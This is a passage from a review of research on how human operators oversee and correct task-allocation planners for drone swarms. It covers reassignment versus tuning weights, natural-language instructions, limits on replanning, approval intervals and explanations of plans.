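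The interviews help explain why people edited the plans. Some replaced one drone with another, disagreed with how max-sum then rearranged the remaining drones, and reassigned those by hand too. This is the problem with drone C in the example above. One participant kept checking each new allocation "from the corner of my eye".

Other complaints were about problems that no single edit could fix. Participants noticed that the planner had no information about which tasks they wanted done first and did not avoid areas they had already explored. An operator can correct a route over searched ground, but the next plan may well contain another. One participant wanted to tell the planner in advance what to do if a particular drone dropped out. Some pairs came close to this with the existing tools by sending two drones to an important area in case they lost one.

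Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that operators need controls for the objective function and feedback on what those controls do. Their system let people set coarse task priorities, but the max-sum algorithm couldn't distinguish between tasks with very similar priorities.

### The MIT experiment with adjustable goals

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested adjustable goals on OPS-USERS, the MIT test bed in which operators review task lists for four unmanned vehicles. Operators could never assign a task to a particular vehicle. The study had three groups of ten operators. The first had a fixed objective function, the second could change it by selecting one of five goals at a time, and the third could select any combination of the five.

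The goals were to cover as much area as possible, carry out the search tasks the operator had created, track targets, destroy hostile targets and save fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule strikes without the operator's permission.

Even with only five switches, the side effects were considerable. When an operator prioritized covering area, the vehicles skipped her own search tasks and stopped actively tracking targets they had already found. An operator who wanted only a somewhat wider search could therefore lose a target.

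Each participant completed two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. In one mission the orders stayed the same. In the other they changed every five minutes: first to search without attacking, then to search two named quadrants, then to track all targets closely, and finally to destroy every hostile target. The main results were:

| | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
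|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the goals per mission | – | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Targets found in the first five minutes under changing orders | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| People who destroyed a target while orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| The same, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found, how long they tracked them or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Under constant orders, for instance, people with the fixed objective found 72% of the targets, compared with 87% and 84% in the other two groups.

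Selecting a single goal worked best when the orders also named a single goal. Operators limited to one goal at a time found about one more target than the others at the start of the mission with changing orders, when they were only supposed to search. When orders named several priorities, these operators had to keep switching. They changed goals more than twice as often as operators who could combine them, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

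All three violations of the orders happened in this group. The planner scheduled strikes only while the operator had selected the goal of destroying hostile targets, and she also had to approve each launch, so she had two chances to prevent each violation. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching probably made mistakes more likely, though they can't rule out poor training or design. Three cases are also weak evidence, since all three would have fallen into the same group about 9% of the time even if the interface had made no difference.

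The gain in awareness is also less certain than it appears in the table. People who could combine goals answered more questions correctly and were better than the fixed group at relabelling targets when new intelligence arrived. But Clare counts about 36 statistical tests in the thesis on the same experiment, and the differences in awareness are not significant after a strict correction for that number. Two findings about the goals remain significant. People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence higher than the fixed group did, and people limited to one goal made more changes. The extra control seems to have made people more confident in themselves but not more satisfied with the planner's plans, since satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

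Across all three groups, 53% of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choice. One participant wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." There may have been good reasons for some of the planner's choices that the screen did not show, such as a vehicle that would soon need fuel.

In the two experiments, people who could reassign drones asked for a way to express their priorities, and people who could set priorities asked to reassign drones. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of control directly, but together they are a fairly good argument for offering both.

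### When the operator's priorities differ from the orders

Clare describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues that shows a risk of adjustable weights. Six people planned missions for several drones against known targets. Some versions of the software had sliders for weighting five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

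A version without adjustable weights produced the best plans by those two measures. Participants said afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than value and time. They still gave their highest rating to the version that gave them the most control over the objective function.

People did not necessarily make the plans worse. Suppose one plan would destroy targets worth 100 points in ten minutes but probably lose two drones, and another would destroy targets worth 90 points in twelve minutes and probably lose none. The first is better on value and time, but many commanders would choose the second. If the commander had forgotten to mention risk, the participants may have improved the plans in a way the scoring could not measure. But if the commander had deliberately accepted the risk, the participants were replacing the commander's priorities with their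 own.

With only six participants, the result is weak evidence about how well people tune planners in general. The conditions were also easier than in a swarm mission, because each search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds and people had up to 15 minutes for the whole plan. Tuning the planner also raises a question of authority that fixing a single pairing mostly avoids. An operator who raises the weight on risk changes mission policy, and the commander may want to limit how far she can adjust that weight.

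Other studies of mission planning do not settle which kind of control is better. Bruni and Cummings, whose work Clare also summarises, tested an interface that combined both kinds for pairing Tomahawk cruise missiles with missions. Planners ranked the criteria behind the weights, let the software find a solution and then adjusted it by hand. They did about as well as with a more manual interface, in far fewer steps. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* compares three ways of dividing a mission-planning task between a person and an automated planner, and finds none clearly best across its measures.

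Thomer's MIT thesis (2007) studied how to help people judge how far to trust a planner they were steering. Participants used the planner to route military aircraft to enemy targets. Controls and displays designed around trust improved the final plans in some cases, but Thomer concluded that operators still needed more information to understand the planner and its solutions.

### Instructions in ordinary language

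An operator who can type or speak to the planner can both reassign drones and change what the planner aims for. "Send A to the first radar" fixes a pairing, "radars matter more than trucks" changes a weight, and "keep heavy charges away from houses" adds a constraint. But many ordinary sentences could be any of these. "Use drone A for radars" might apply to the radar on the screen or to every radar for the rest of the mission, and "prioritise the radar" leaves unclear whether its weight should be 2 or 3.5. In the three-drone example, a weight of 2 changes nothing, but 3.5 redirects the whole swarm.

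In *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay (2026) compared three ways of planning routes for a simulated ship in the Gulf of Mexico. The thirty participants steered the ship with clicks, chose constraints from menus or typed what they wanted. The language model GPT-4 turned the typed text into code that gave constraints to a conventional scheduler and a cost formula to a route planner. The menus used the same scheduler and route planner.

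Participants spent 27% less time planning with typed instructions than with menus, and rated their workload lower (15.8 versus 26.4). Both methods produced equally good routes, which took about 1% longer than the ideal ones. Steering by hand required the least planning time, but the ship then took 62% longer than it should have. The scenarios gave typing some advantage, since two of the five kinds involved requests that the menus could not directly express, such as visiting every city east of the starting point. However, a major purpose of typing is to allow requests that no programmer anticipated.

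The language model misread the instructions in about 5% of attempts. A common error was to treat "go to A, B, C" as "go to A, B or C". The scheduler then planned a good route for the wrong list of stops. In a swarm, the same misreading could leave a target unsearched.

Participants in the ship study were well placed to notice such errors because they had watched a video of the route they were supposed to reproduce, which a swarm operator doesn't have. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably misread fewer instructions, but even a better model can't tell from an ambiguous sentence alone what the operator meant. Some participants preferred the menus because they showed every setting that went into the plan.

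In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten operators gave spoken or written instructions to three simulated drones. Before the drones flew, the system showed the operator a summary of the plan and let her inspect the language model's reasoning and the program code. She could reject the plan in her own words, and the model then treated her objection as a high-priority constraint and planned again.

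With this review, 94 of 100 missions succeeded, compared with 62 of 100 when the system carried out its first plan unreviewed. In half of the 38 failures, a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared during the mission. An operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid part of the map. Only part of the difference can therefore be credited to operators' skill at finding faults in a finished plan, because they often gave the planner useful information it lacked.

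The experiment also provides little evidence about allocation. One drone always made the map, another searched for survivors and the third relayed radio messages, so the model never had to choose which drone did which job. The reported drop in workload, from 71.2 to 28.3, is relative to operators who had to write and debug the mission code themselves, which hardly any commander would do. Ji and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether reviewing the plans added to the workload, since their results table shows a lower workload with review but their discussion reports a higher one.

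A language model can also leave allocation to a conventional planner. *TACOS* (2025) describes a system in which a model turns instructions into calls to a library of swarm actions, and notes that programmers could make existing allocation algorithms available in the same way. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a system that turns commands into structured tasks and tells the operator how it interpreted them.

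This feedback is more useful when it states what the software has changed and which drones will be affected. If the operator types "prioritise the radar" and the software replies that it will now prioritise the radar, she can't tell how it interpreted her instruction. If it replies that it has raised the weight of all radars from 1 to 3.5, and that drones A, B and C will change targets, she can see that it applied her instruction to every radar when she meant only one.

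### Choosing between them

The best choice depends on why the operator disagrees with the planner. If she knows something about one drone or one target, such as which drone has the better camera, she should change that assignment herself. If she keeps correcting the same kind of choice, the weights in the planner's objective are probably wrong, and changing them once could replace many separate corrections. If something must never happen, she needs to add a constraint.

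Fixing a pairing takes a click or two, and the operator sees the effect at once. Before the change takes effect, the software can list every drone that would move and the points that would be lost, so she can still cancel. Finding a good weight usually takes several attempts, and most of its effects are on future plans. Software could make these effects easier to foresee by recomputing the last twenty plans with the new weights and showing which pairings would have been different. It could also give each weight change an expiry time, because a weight stays in force until somebody remembers to reset it, whereas a fixed pairing stops mattering once the drone has finished its task.

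The two methods also leave different records of what the person decided. For the example at the start of this section, the log might contain the following:

| Method | Log entry | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reassignment | Operator fixed A on target 1. Planner moved B and C. Total fell from 20 to 18. | Why she wanted A there, and whether she noticed the other moves |
| Retuning | Operator raised the weight of radars from 1 to 3.5. | Which pairings she wanted to change, and whether she foresaw the later ones |
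| Ordinary language | Operator wrote "prioritise the radar". Software raised the weight of radars from 1 to 3.5. | Whether she meant one radar or all of them, and whether she checked the translation |

When an operator assigns a particular drone to a task, it is easy to tell which part of the plan came from her. The Southampton display showed this during the mission by drawing the paths people had specified differently from those max-sum had chosen. When she changes the planner's weights instead, no assignment is identified as hers, although she may have influenced all of them. An investigator could recompute each plan with the old weights to see what changed, but only if the system had saved the drones' positions, battery levels and other inputs at the time. If operators give orders in ordinary language, the log has to keep both the original wording and the system's translation so that an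 investigator can tell whether an order was bad or mistranslated.

None of these entries reliably includes a reason, and a badly designed screen can lead operators to record a false one. In the MIT experiment, orders forbade attacks for the first ten minutes of one mission, but people with the fixed objective could not stop the planner from scheduling strikes. When the software asked for permission to fire, they could only approve the strike or cancel it by changing the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten people in the group cancelled a strike this way at least once, and many never changed the label back when the orders later allowed attacks. Anyone reading the log would conclude that they were unsure what the target was, when they were obeying an order not to fire.

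## How often should the planner ask for approval of a new plan?

A planner can find a slightly better plan every few seconds because its information keeps changing. If it shows the operator every new plan, she has no time to read any of them, but if it holds them back, the drones keep following a plan based on old information.

### Why plans keep changing

In the three-drone example, the best plan sends A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3, for 20 points. Suppose a clearer camera image raises the value of sending C to target 1 from 8 to 9.5. The best plan now swaps the targets of B and C, for 20.5 points. A change in one of the nine values has redirected two of the three drones for a gain of 2.5%.

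The two plans tie when C's value on target 1 is 9. If the estimate keeps moving between 8.5 and 9.5, B and C swap targets at every update and may reach neither. Each swap raises the plan's score because the objective function doesn't count the time and battery that the drones lose by turning round.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) defines plan churn as frequent replanning that conspicuously changes the first steps of a route when nothing relevant to the mission has changed. It lists mundane causes, such as tiny drifts in estimated costs or slow shifts in the weights given to risk, time and energy.

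A small change can spread further when each drone has several targets to visit in sequence. In the bundle algorithm, a drone that loses the second of five targets to a higher bid also gives up the last three. Those three go back to auction, and the drones that win them may have to change their own routes. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tests a version of the algorithm in which a drone that loses a target also gives up the later ones.

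One measure of churning is wasted distance. *Decentralised Multi-Demic Evolutionary Approach to the Dynamic Multi-Agent Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) compares the path each agent travelled with the straight lines between its tasks, in the order it completed them. Researchers also measure plan stability, which *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) describes as the difference between the original plan and the new one. An operator who has to approve plans will care more about stability, because she has to reread each pairing of drone and task that changes.

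### Keeping a plan stable

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum improvement, θ (theta). The planner proposes a new plan x only if

V(x) ≥ (1 + θ) · V(x₀)

where x₀ is the plan that the drones are following and V is a plan's score on the latest values. In OPS-USERS, Cummings and colleagues set θ at 10%, and Clare and colleagues used 5% in a later version. If the current plan is worth 20 points, a new one has to score 22 or 21, so the operator would not see the 20.5-point plan under either setting. In exchange, the swarm may miss gains of almost 2 points at 10%, or 1 point at 5%.

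The planner can also charge a penalty, λ (lambda), for each changed pairing. It then picks the plan that maximises

V(x) − λ · d(x, x₀)

where d is the number of drones that get a different target. With λ = 0.5, the new plan scores 20.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 19.5, so the old one stays. The loss is never more than λ times the number of changes avoided, which here comes to 1 point. In the linear assignment problem, adding λ to the value of every current pairing has the same effect, so the planner needs no new solver. The penalty would also have helped the operator who fixed A on target 1 and saw the planner move C to gain a single point. With any λ above 1, C would have kept its target.

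A frozen period sets a minimum time τ (tau) between plans, so a plan that takes effect at time t₀ stays in place until at least t₀ + τ. This limits how long the swarm misses an improvement, but not how large the improvement is. If C's value on target 1 jumped to 15, the better plan would score 26, and the swarm would lose 6 points if it attacked before the freeze ended. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) varied such waiting times in a simplified simulation. Longer waits reduced churning, but overly restrictive ones could lower task success when failures could not override them. A freeze therefore needs exceptions, such as one for an abort order.

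In event-triggered replanning, the software computes a new plan only after a significant event, such as the appearance of a new target or a large change in one of the values:

|aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ| > δ for at least one pairing

Here aᵢⱼ is the latest value of sending drone i to target j, and bᵢⱼ is its value when the planner made the current plan. With δ (delta) set at 2, C's rise of 1.5 is too small to reach the trigger. But many small changes can add up without any of them reaching it. If every value can change by up to δ, a plan for n drones can in principle fall 2nδ points behind the best one, or 12 points for three drones when δ is 2.

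Once an event triggers replanning, the drones have to agree on a new allocation quickly. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls this speed critical when tasks change during a mission. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a variant of the bundle algorithm that resets only part of the previous allocation in each round of bidding. The vehicles agree sooner but coordinate less well than they would after a full reset.

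Finally, the planner can smooth noisy inputs by using a running average instead of the latest estimate, for example 20% of the new estimate plus 80% of the previous average. A single stray reading of 9.5 then raises C's value only from 8 to 8.3. But if the value really has risen to 9.5, the average takes five updates to exceed 9 and change the plan. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, in *Real-time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, likewise make the bundle algorithm less sensitive to sensor noise to reduce churning.

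The table below shows each rule applied to six updates, ten seconds apart. C's value on target 1 at these updates is 8, 9.5, 8.5, 9.5, 8.5 and 10.5 in turn. The original plan takes effect at the first update.

| Rule | Swaps of B and C | Average points below the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch to the best plan | 5 | 0 |
| Minimum improvement of 5% | 1, at the sixth update | 0.17 |
| Minimum improvement of 10% | 0 | 0.42 |
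| Penalty of 0.5 per changed pairing | 1, at the sixth update | 0.17 |
| Frozen period of 30 seconds | 1, at the fourth update | 0.17 |
| Replanning after a change of more than 2 | 1, at the sixth update | 0.17 |
| Running average with 20% weight on new estimates | 0 | 0.42 |

Always switching has no drawback in theory, but it makes B and C turn round five times in 50 seconds. The frozen period reduces this to one swap, but the freeze happens to end during one of the brief rises, so the drones are stuck with the new plan when the value falls again. It therefore makes sense to combine a freeze with another rule. *The Irrational Machine* combines a minimum improvement, a short commitment to the first steps of an accepted plan, and smoothing. Each rule is simple enough to explain to an operator in a sentence.

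### What an alert threshold can hide

The effect of a 5% or 10% alert threshold depends on the size of the swarm. If thirty drones have a plan worth 200 points, a 5% threshold suppresses alerts for any improvement below 10 points. The radar truck in the farmhouse example was worth 10 points, so a new plan that added a 90% chance of destroying such a truck would not trigger an alert. Setting the threshold as a fixed number of points avoids this problem, but a large swarm will then produce more alerts.

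The threshold also responds only to changes that the objective function counts. If a family car pulls up at the farmhouse, the current plan's score stays the same, so no better plan appears and the operator receives no alert. Other changes should trigger an alert regardless of the gain in score, such as adding a target or sending a larger charge to an existing one.

An alert can also be unnecessary even though the score has improved. Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner treats a plan that scores 1% higher as better, while its users may be just as satisfied with the old one. In OPS-USERS, the threshold controlled only the prompts, so raising it would have interrupted the operator less often but might not have reduced the task swaps that the vehicles made among themselves.

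### Letting operators set the interval

In the first OPS-USERS experiment, operators received prompts at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and many ignored them. Clare and colleagues therefore added a dial to the map that let operators choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Operators could still open the plan comparison screen at any time.

All 29 participants had already used the test bed, either in an earlier experiment or in a practice session just beforehand. Each completed three 15-minute missions, one starting with prompts every 30 seconds, one every 45 and one every 120. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%).

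| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Interval over the whole mission, mean | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Interval over the whole mission, median | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Final interval, mean | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Operators who ended with prompts off | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On average, operators lengthened the short intervals and shortened the long one, so the final settings were closer together than the starting intervals. But individual settings varied widely, with standard deviations of around 70 seconds, so the experiment did not identify one interval that suited everyone. These figures exclude missions in which the operator turned the prompts off.

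Clare and colleagues conclude that the starting interval had a framing effect, meaning that people chose settings close to it. But their analysis includes missions in which the operator never touched the dial, so part of the effect may be that people left the default alone. Either way, whoever sets the default has considerable influence over how often an operator is prompted.

Participants found the fewest targets and tracked targets for the least time in the missions that started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets in the missions that started at 45 seconds. The area searched did not differ significantly.

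It's unclear why the starting interval mattered. It had no significant effect on how often, on average, people opened the comparison screen, although their habits varied more when it was 120 seconds. The average interval they set didn't correlate with any measure of performance either. Perhaps frequent prompts are distracting even when the operator doesn't respond to them. The missions also used different scenarios, though Clare and colleagues considered them similar in difficulty. The result is a good reason to avoid a default of 30 seconds in a system like OPS-USERS, but it doesn't establish that 45 seconds is right for other swarms.

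Workload, measured by the share of time people were busy and by their own ratings, did not differ between the three starts. Clare and colleagues attribute this to the dial, because Cummings and colleagues had found higher workload with rapid fixed prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no group without a dial, and Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the dial did not improve performance overall.

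### When the mission itself keeps changing

Fewer prompts help only if the operator has time to wait. In an earlier MIT experiment, reported in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell varied how often events forced operators to change the plan. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones started with a complete plan, and each target had a fixed time window for the attack. In the slower mission, seven unexpected events disrupted the plan, such as a new target, a new threat area or a system failure that sent a drone home. The faster mission had 13, some in groups of two or three within a minute.

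Each participant flew both missions with one of four levels of decision support:

| Level | What the software provided |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for delaying particular attacks |
| Super-active | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it |

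People scored significantly lower in the faster mission. The level of support made no significant difference in the slower mission, but in the faster one the active level produced the worst scores, although it was meant to prevent overload. Its users requested many delays, trying to fix the schedule for the entire mission while more urgent work piled up. The warnings covered up to 15 minutes ahead, and those about later events were much less likely to come true, but people under stress treated them all as equally likely. A planner that asks for approval of changes far in the future could cause the same problem.

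*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that drones spent much of the mission waiting for their operators. It attributes 63% of the waiting time in the slower mission and 72% in the faster one to operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Some overloaded operators coped by neglecting part of the swarm. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four drones at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets.

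The most serious mistakes were wrongful strikes, with seven in the faster mission and one in the slower. Mitchell and colleagues call these targets friendly in their summary, but in the results section they count attacks on any target that commanders had already removed from the order. The operator had received a red message with a sound for each removal, so she had either missed it or failed to act in time.

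The researchers found a statistically significant difference between the missions (p = 0.034), but the faster mission also gave each person more opportunities to make this mistake, nominally three rather than two. If people had been equally likely to err at every opportunity, at least seven of the eight mistakes would have fallen in the faster mission about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore provides some, though not very strong, evidence that frequent changes make people strike cancelled targets.

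The case against automatic firing is even weaker. According to the same summary, the super-active level had more of these mistaken strikes, which Cummings and Mitchell suggest may be due to automation bias. But people at the manual level, who gave every firing command themselves, also made more of them than people at the two middle levels. The differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and each level had only three people.

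### The time available to read a plan

If a new plan arrives every T seconds and the operator can spend a share u of her time reading plans, she has u · T seconds for each. The rest of her time goes to identifying targets, answering messages and watching the drones. For a plan with ten pairings and u = 0.3, this gives:

| Interval between plans | Time per plan | Time per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 s | 0.3 s |
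| 30 s | 9 s | 0.9 s |
| 45 s | 13.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 120 s | 36 s | 3.6 s |

The ten-second row matches the pace at which OPS-USERS could find better plans. Suppose the operator needs three seconds to consider the drone, target and charge in one pairing. She then needs 30 seconds to review the whole plan, which takes her 100 seconds alongside her other work. If a proposal arrives every ten seconds, she will have read six of the 60 that arrive in ten minutes.

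A queue would make matters worse, because the operator would be approving older and older plans. The software should keep only the latest proposal waiting. But it must not update the plan on her screen while she is reading it, or she could approve pairings she has never seen.

Showing the operator only the changes saves a great deal of time. If two pairings out of ten have changed, she can check them in six seconds and keep up with a new plan every 20 seconds. Penalizing changes to pairings reduces their number, which gives her more time to check each one. However, an unchanged pairing may have become inappropriate since she approved it. If she had approved a heavy charge for a truck beside a farmhouse and a family car then arrived, that pairing would not appear on the list of changes.

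### An old approved plan or a new unapproved one

While the operator is reading, the drones can follow the old plan, which she has approved, or switch to the new one, which she hasn't. Let L be the value lost by keeping the old plan, p the probability that the old plan is flawed by now, q the probability that the new one is flawed, and F the harm from a flawed plan, in the same points as L. Keeping the old plan is better if

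(q − p) · F > L

In the earlier comparison of two operators, 20% of all proposals were flawed, but only 5% of those that Maya approved. If the new plan gains 0.5 points, the drones should stay with the plan she approved whenever a flaw would do more than about 3.3 points of harm. If the new plan gains 6 points, they should stay only if the harm would exceed 40 points. Tom's approval doesn't make a plan any safer, so there is no reason to wait for it.

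Maya's approval also becomes less valuable as the plan ages. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second covers a kilometre in the 100 seconds she needs to read the next plan, and it may stop beside a house. That raises p, and once p reaches q, the approved plan is no safer than the new one. An approval to attack could therefore expire after a set time, and the drones would then keep searching or circle until the operator has looked again. Waiting uses up battery and may let a target escape, but it keeps the drones from attacking on an outdated approval or without one.

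Only some changes need the operator's approval. A new search route can usually take effect at once, because a mistake does little harm and the operator can reverse it. A new target or a larger charge near a house should wait for her approval. The swap of B and C could belong in either group. If the two drones carry the same charge, the swap is hardly worth interrupting her for, but if C carries a heavier one and target 1 is beside the farmhouse, she needs to see the change even though it gains only half a point.

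A veto period is a compromise in which the new plan takes effect unless the operator objects in time. At the super-active level in the MIT experiment, the software announced each arming or firing action up to 30 seconds ahead. This can work for an operator who is watching and has a reliable link. In a swarm like Swarmer's, where the operator can transmit only once a minute, a 30-second veto period could start and end between two transmissions, and the plan would take effect before she could object.

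## Do explanations help operators judge an allocation?

An operator approving a swap between two drones may want to know the reason for it. Facts about those two drones are often not enough to explain it, because which drone gets a target usually depends on what the other drones would otherwise do.

In the three-drone example, she might ask why A does not take target 1, where it would score more points than B or C would. It does not because B would then lose more points than A and C together would gain, and the total would fall from 20 to 18. A complete answer therefore has to mention all three drones, and in a large swarm it could become very long.

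Studies of such explanations measure whether people like an explanation, whether they accept more plans after reading it, and whether they get better at telling good plans from bad ones. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only the last improves oversight, since the extra plans people accept may include flawed ones.

### Comparing the plan with the operator's alternative

Most "why" questions about a plan imply an alternative that the person expected. A contrastive explanation works out that alternative and reports how it differs from the plan. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, describe a method that does this in three steps:

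1. The user names a property that she expected the plan to have, such as A on target 1.
2. The software adds this property as a constraint and solves the problem again.
3. It lists the changes and what each one adds to the score or takes away from it.

In the second step, the software looks for the plan x that maximises

α · V(x) − β · z(x, x₀)

where V is the plan's score, x₀ is the original plan and z counts the pairings that appear in only one of the two plans. A large α gives the best plan with the requested property. A large β gives the plan closest to the original, which makes the explanation shorter. In the three-drone example, the two settings give different answers:

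| | Large α | Large β |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Target 1 | Target 1 |
| Drone B | Target 3 | Target 2 |
| Drone C | Target 2 | Target 3, as before |
| Drones that change target | 3 | 2 |
| Total score | 18 | 17 |
| Reported loss | 2 | 3 |

The shorter explanation overstates how many points the operator's change would lose. If she would give up two points, but not three, for better pictures of target 1, she would wrongly reject the change. The two settings often give different results. When Zehtabi and colleagues asked 100 questions about small task allocation problems, the settings gave the same loss and the same number of changes in only 30 cases.

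A counterfactual explanation instead gives the inputs that would have produced the plan she expected. A would take target 1 if its value there were above 12, or if its value at target 2 were below 7. Zehtabi and colleagues object that these explanations can point to changes nobody can make, such as shortening the distance between two places. But an operator checking a plan wants to know whether a value could be wrong, not how to change it, and these thresholds show her how large the error would have to be to change the plan.

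Zehtabi and colleagues tested their explanations on 207 computer science students, each of whom saw two or three scenarios with a plan that treated them badly. Some saw only the loss their preferred alternative would cause, and others saw the full list of changes. A comparison group read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". In the task allocation scenario, average satisfaction with the plan was 1.79 out of 5 beforehand. It rose to 2.70 with the loss alone and 2.59 with the full list, but was 1.63 after the apology. The desire to complain fell from 3.82 to 2.67 with the loss alone and 2.89 with the full list, but was 4.00 after the apology.

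So the content of the explanation mattered. But every plan in the study was optimal, so nobody had a flawed plan to find. The students were also in the position of people who had received a bad deal, not of a supervisor checking one for others. A flawed plan with an equally tidy list of changes might have calmed them just as well.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested explanations on a task closer to an operator's job, supervising software that steers ships away from collisions. Participants liked contrastive explanations, especially comparisons with other manoeuvres. However, they were less certain that the information was enough to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and their answers suggested a higher workload.

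### Following the alternative to its end

*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes software that explains an allocation by simulating how the rest of the team would respond to an objection. The software divides tasks among people who each want to keep their own burden low. It simulates a negotiation in which team members take turns proposing an allocation, and each of the others rejects an offer if they expect a better one later. It then proposes the allocation the team would settle on.

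If someone objects and wants to move a task to a colleague, the software simulates a new negotiation from that suggestion. It shows the rejections and counter-offers as a tree, ending in an allocation that leaves the objector no better off than the original. A swarm planner could use the same format to show drone A taking target 1, drone B losing it and moving to target 3, and drone C filling the gap at target 2.

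In one experiment, 38 students considered how to divide the work for a restaurant meal and a class project. Most thought the proposed allocation was fair. The others chose an alternative and rated three explanations from 1 to 5: the negotiation tree, a bare statement that their teammates would not accept the alternative, and a full list of everyone's costs.

| Explanation | Meal: understandable | Meal: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
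|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Full list of costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

For the class project, which had five tasks instead of three, the tree was the most convincing explanation and the hardest to understand. The scores come only from the people who had objected, fewer than half of the 38. In a second experiment, 40 graduate students divided the work on a research paper, and those who objected saw only the tree. They found it understandable and moderately convincing.

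Zahedi and colleagues also prove that the software can find such a rebuttal to any alternative the person suggests, as long as it has everyone's true costs. This guarantee is only partly helpful for oversight, because if one of the costs is wrong, the software will build its rebuttal on the wrong figure and the tree will look no different.

### Naming the constraint

When the operator's alternative is infeasible, it has no score to compare, but the explanation can give the constraint that rules it out. For example, drone C cannot take target 3 because the flight needs 14 minutes of battery and C has 12. This may be the easiest kind of explanation to check, since the operator can look up both figures.

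According to Zehtabi and colleagues, most work on explaining optimisation models deals with infeasibility, often by finding a minimal set of constraints to relax. Suppose each target is limited to one drone, and the operator fixes drone A on target 1 and drones B and C on target 2. The software can show that she has to release B or C, or allow two drones on one target, and that A's pairing doesn't contribute to the conflict.

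An explanation can mislead the operator if it names only one constraint when several apply. A drone carrying a heavy explosive might be unable to attack the truck beside the farmhouse both because its battery is low and because a rule forbids heavy explosives near houses. If the software mentions only the battery, she may waste time looking for another drone with the same explosive.

Constraints also cannot fully explain why the planner rejected a feasible alternative. "Target 1 takes only one drone, and B has it" is true, but it doesn't explain why the planner assigned B instead of A. Explaining that requires comparing the plans' totals or using the target prices used earlier to prove the plan optimal.

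In a distributed swarm, each drone may have only some of the constraints. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) develops explanations for problems that several agents solve together, and tests how long those explanations should be. Participants read explanations for an imaginary schedule of two meetings among four people. They strongly preferred shorter explanations, and the preference grew with the difference in length. They judged which explanation was easier to understand and which they would pass on to others, but not whether the schedule was good.

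*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains the behaviour of agents that have learned to act separately, including why they did not do a task. In a more demanding test, participants saw a map with a failed task and an explanation of which conditions had not been met, then predicted what the agents would do on a second map. They answered more questions correctly than people given a simpler explanation. Prediction is a better sign of understanding than a satisfaction score, but an operator who can predict a planner's pairings may still not know which of them are appropriate.

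### Finding errors in the planner's inputs

In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) recognise that the planner may produce the best plan for a problem that somebody described wrongly, for example by entering the wrong speed for a vehicle. Their explanations are meant to help the operator find such errors as well as to justify correct plans.

When the operator asks why a robot does not have a certain task, the software gives the robot that task, recomputes the schedule and routes, and compares the result with the original plan. If the new plan is infeasible, the software shows the mismatch between what the task requires and what the robot can do.

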